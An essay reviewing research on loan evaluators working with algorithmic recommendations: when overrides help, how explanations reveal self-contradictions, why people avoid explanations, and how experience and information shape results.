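People don't always correct bias. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) compared the shares of creditworthy men and creditworthy women that evaluators at a microlending platform approved. It found that the evaluators were biased themselves, partly because of their preferences and partly because of mistaken beliefs about risk.

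### Overrides aimed at the right cases

The second experiment, in Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), focused more closely on cases where evaluators disagreed with the algorithm. It used a similar crossed design, varying whether information was limited or rich and whether the algorithm's rationale was shown. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

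Lu described the mechanism in an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so accepting its recommendation was usually sensible, and the gains came from the few cases in which it was wrong. Seeing the algorithm's main factors made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, but they did not disagree much more often.

Which recommendations evaluators override can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications, and evaluators override 60 of its recommendations whether or not they see reasons. Without reasons, 20 of the overrides correct a mistake and 40 introduce one, leaving 880 correct decisions. With reasons, 45 correct a mistake and 15 introduce one, leaving 930. The evaluators disagree with the algorithm 6% of the time in both cases, but they are more accurate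 than it only when they see reasons.

In a two-option decision, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides reject wrong recommendations, and most of the used-car participants' overrides rejected correct ones. Lu found that too much disagreement also worsened loan decisions. An evaluator who overrode 250 of the 1,000 recommendations would make only 850 correct decisions even if she caught all 100 errors, compared with 900 if she accepted every recommendation.

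Evaluators found the right cases by noticing when the factors in the rationale seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case, which Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. For instance, an algorithm might recommend approving a shopkeeper's loan and list among its main factors a recent missed payment and large debts to other lenders. An evaluator can see that those factors count against approval without knowing how the algorithm works, but the recommendation alone would not reveal the problem.

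By contrast, general differences between how evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led evaluators to disagree with it more, but not to make better decisions. For example, an evaluator who distrusts self-employed borrowers will override many approvals, whether or not they are wrong. Lu called the useful behaviour "sensitivity to inconsistency" and distinguished it from scepticism towards AI.

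This supports the view that reasons make a recommendation checkable, specifically its second and third premises: that a mistake is visible in the reasons, and that the reviewer can recognise it. Persuasion alone does not easily explain the result, because it would have reduced disagreement with right and wrong recommendations alike. But contradictions are unusually easy errors to spot. An algorithm can be consistent and wrong, as when it recommends refusing the electrician because of a debt she has already cleared, and the evaluator would then have no contradiction to notice.

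It also creates a risk for lenders who use a language model to turn the factors into prose. A fluent writer tends to explain away conflicts between factors. For example, the model might write that the shopkeeper's debts show how many lenders trust him. The paragraph would read better than the list, but it would remove the conflict that the evaluators used as a signal.

According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. He attributed the change to corrections in particular cases and said that overall approval standards had not shifted. His account does not give the size of these changes. A small rise in bad approvals could also have gone undetected. If evaluators approved 50 more people and one in ten defaulted, there would be only five extra defaults.

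The two papers share two authors and nearly the same design, so neither is a fully independent check on the other. The replication files for *The Power of Disagreement* are public, so other researchers can check the analysis. Repeating the study with a different lender and algorithm would be more informative.

### Judging refusals without a repayment record

A default rate measures only the loans that evaluators approved, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It can't show whether a refusal was a mistake, and evaluators can lower it just by refusing more people.

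Suppose that 900 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay. An algorithm approves 800 applicants, of whom 42 default, a rate of about 5.2%. Evaluators then approve only 650, of whom 20 default, a rate of about 3.1%. These default rates match those in Lu and Zhang's experiment, but in this example the algorithm refuses 142 people who would have repaid, and the evaluators refuse 270. The lender avoids 22 defaults but turns away 128 more good customers. Those customers are worse off, and the lender gains only if the 22 defaults would have lost it more than the 128 good loans would have earned.

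Without approval rates, the business school's published default rates don't rule out that evaluators only became stricter. Lu and Zhang also report that accuracy improved and gender gaps narrowed, which would be surprising if that were the whole explanation. Lu addresses the problem directly for *The Power of Disagreement* by stating that approval standards did not shift. But his claim about wrongful refusals requires some estimate of who would have repaid, and the interview doesn't describe one. The finding on bad approvals is easier to trust, since the lender could observe those defaults.

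There are several ways to estimate the missing outcomes, none of them perfect:

- A lender can approve everyone for a while, or a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This gives the cleanest answer, and the lender pays for it in defaults.
- Researchers can predict how refused applicants would have behaved from approved applicants with similar files. The prediction will be wrong if evaluators refused people because of something the file doesn't record.
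- Some refused applicants apply again and succeed. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* drew on a platform with many repeat applications and combined them with a statistical model of how evaluators decide. People who come back may differ from those who give up, though, and their finances may have changed in the meantime.

Laboratory experiments often use old cases with recorded answers, which can hide mistakes in those answers. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, a participant's answer counted as correct if it matched the lender's recorded decision to grant or refuse the loan, which may itself have been a mistake. Explanations that improved accuracy on this test would have made people better at imitating a lender, but perhaps no better at predicting repayment.

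### Explanations that people chose not to see

In both field experiments, the researchers decided who received explanations, but many real systems offer them only on request. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) examines when people ask for one. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their choices could determine what happened to real $10,000 loans. Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants.

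Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or approve both. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid, which aligned their incentives with the lender's.

About 80% of participants who had the choice looked at the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The bonus for repayment made people more likely to seek the prediction and less likely to seek the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the bonus increased avoidance of explanations by 8.8 percentage points.

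Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or gender would have to choose between their bonus and fairness, and could avoid the choice by not looking at the explanation. Two variations support this interpretation. The difference between the bonus groups shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. If participants had avoided explanations just to save time, these changes should have had little effect.

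When an explanation did reveal that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This was a 40.6% increase over the comparison group, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the shift. In this case the explanation changed which outcome people wanted, and a score based only on repayment would have counted many of their overrides of the AI as errors.

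Participants also disapproved of others who chose not to find out whether race and gender mattered. They could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for people who had made that choice.

A lender that pays evaluators according to repayment and shows the reasons only when they click a button might therefore lose the fairness benefit that Lu and Zhang found, because the evaluators who gain most from the algorithm's reliance on gaming would have the least incentive to discover it. Chan's participants were not professional evaluators, who also have to think about regulators and colleagues, so the effect could be weaker or stronger at work.

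Chan's second experiment examined a more innocent reason for skipping explanations. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

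This information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap drove the label, participants now knew that the AI had misread it and could discount the warning. Otherwise, the warning still stood. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the logic, in which case it went up by 23.7%.

A made-up example shows what they missed. Suppose the employment gap causes half of such labels. A borrower with a harmless gap repays 80% of the time if the gap caused the label, and 40% of the time if something else did. Someone who knows the gap is harmless, but not what caused the label, will predict repayment and be right 60% of the time. With the explanation, she predicts repayment when the gap caused the label and default when it didn't, and is right 70% of the time. For someone who doesn't know why the borrower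 stopped working, both cases look equally risky, so the explanation doesn't improve her predictions.

The electrician's reviewer would be in the same position if she knew about the car loan. The result suggests that she might think her own knowledge made the explanation unnecessary. Lenders who want evaluators to combine their own knowledge with the explanation would do better to show the explanation by default.

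### Explanation types and the enjoyment of thinking

The loan experiment by Cau and Spano tested whether some kinds of explanation work better than others, and whether it matters how much people enjoy effortful thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a short questionnaire. The participants had little lending experience, so they practised on eight applications with feedback before judging the eight that counted.

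Cau and Spano told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, but chose the final eight cases so that it was right about only five. Neither feature attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) significantly improved accuracy at the 0.01 threshold they had set. Their claim that counterfactuals helped rests on exploratory analyses, which are also hard to interpret. They report that counterfactuals increased agreement with correct recommendations but tended to lower accuracy on them, even though agreeing with a correct recommendation is the same as being accurate. The coefficients make more sense if counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong, which would be encouraging but needs to be tested in a new study.

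The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would follow a recommendation, even though only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. In their comments, some participants asked for what Toulmin called backing. Twelve of those who saw rules complained that the rules were hard to understand or came without reasoning, and ten who saw feature attributions wanted to know why the facts had the weights they did.

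People who enjoyed effortful thought were no more accurate than others when they had explanations (p = 0.78). In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) then combined data from 146 participants in this experiment with data from 96 people who had screened job applicants. Cau and Spano compared feature attributions, which concern a single case, with rules and summaries of the model's behaviour.

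When the AI was right, people who saw feature attributions had 46% higher odds of deciding correctly. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature attributions reduced over-reliance from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those with a high one. Perhaps people who like thinking used the list of factors to make sense of a bad recommendation.

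That pattern would matter to lenders, who presumably want thoughtful evaluators, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The rates are also uncertain, since the paper's regression implies that people screening job applicants copied wrong recommendations between 62% and 81% of the time. Neither analysis suggests that a lender could solve the problem by hiring people who enjoy thinking.

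### Why the evaluators did better than lay people

The obvious explanation is that someone who has handled thousands of applications knows which facts usually go together, and so notices an odd rationale. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers use striking figures as red flags to decide where to look for "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database. An explanation that lists the algorithm's main factors could direct their attention in the same way.

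But experience doesn't guarantee a benefit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed proposals for innovations. The research suggests that people can make worse decisions when an AI system explains its recommendation than when it only gives one. Feature attributions didn't measurably help the three fraud analysts, who were also experienced.

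Experienced people's contribution also varies with their circumstances. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. An experiment that tests fresh, attentive evaluators may therefore overstate how well the same people would do when tired.

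Repeated cases might also help because an evaluator who sees the same algorithm's factors every day can learn what a normal rationale looks like, while a participant who judges eight loans has little chance to. But repetition can also teach people the algorithm's weights until they stop questioning them, as the lending game by Bauer and colleagues showed. Neither field experiment varied how long evaluators had worked with the algorithm, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

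The case for richer files is better, because Lu and Zhang varied the amount of information experimentally and found that explanations alone were not enough. Most laboratory tasks give people about ten facts, and the algorithm has usually used all of them, so a participant who doubts the explanation has no other information to check it against.

Still, people who have extra information may not use it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran an experiment on how 752 people used private knowledge relevant to overriding an AI. Seeing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, made people trust and agree with it more and rely less on what only they knew, nearly the opposite of what happened with the loan evaluators.

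The difference may lie in the kind of reason given. The evaluators saw key factors, which can visibly conflict with each other or with the recommendation. Step-by-step reasoning toward a conclusion shows fewer such conflicts. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Park and colleagues suggest that lay people can also use a contradiction when there is one, but a single rule like those in the FCA experiment can't contradict itself.

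The kind of reason can't fully explain the result, because the fraud analysts also saw lists of factors. The result probably comes from richer files combined with factors that can conflict, with experience helping evaluators recognise the conflict. An experiment could test this by varying the size of the file and the form of the reasons for both evaluators and lay people.

Lenders may also be able to improve decisions without explanations. In a randomised experiment by Ruru Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions when they saw a coarse AI risk signal than when they saw a precise score or the application alone. Adapting the signal to each specialist could improve decisions further. Ideally, a trial of explanations would also test a coarse signal, because it takes no longer to read than a bare recommendation.
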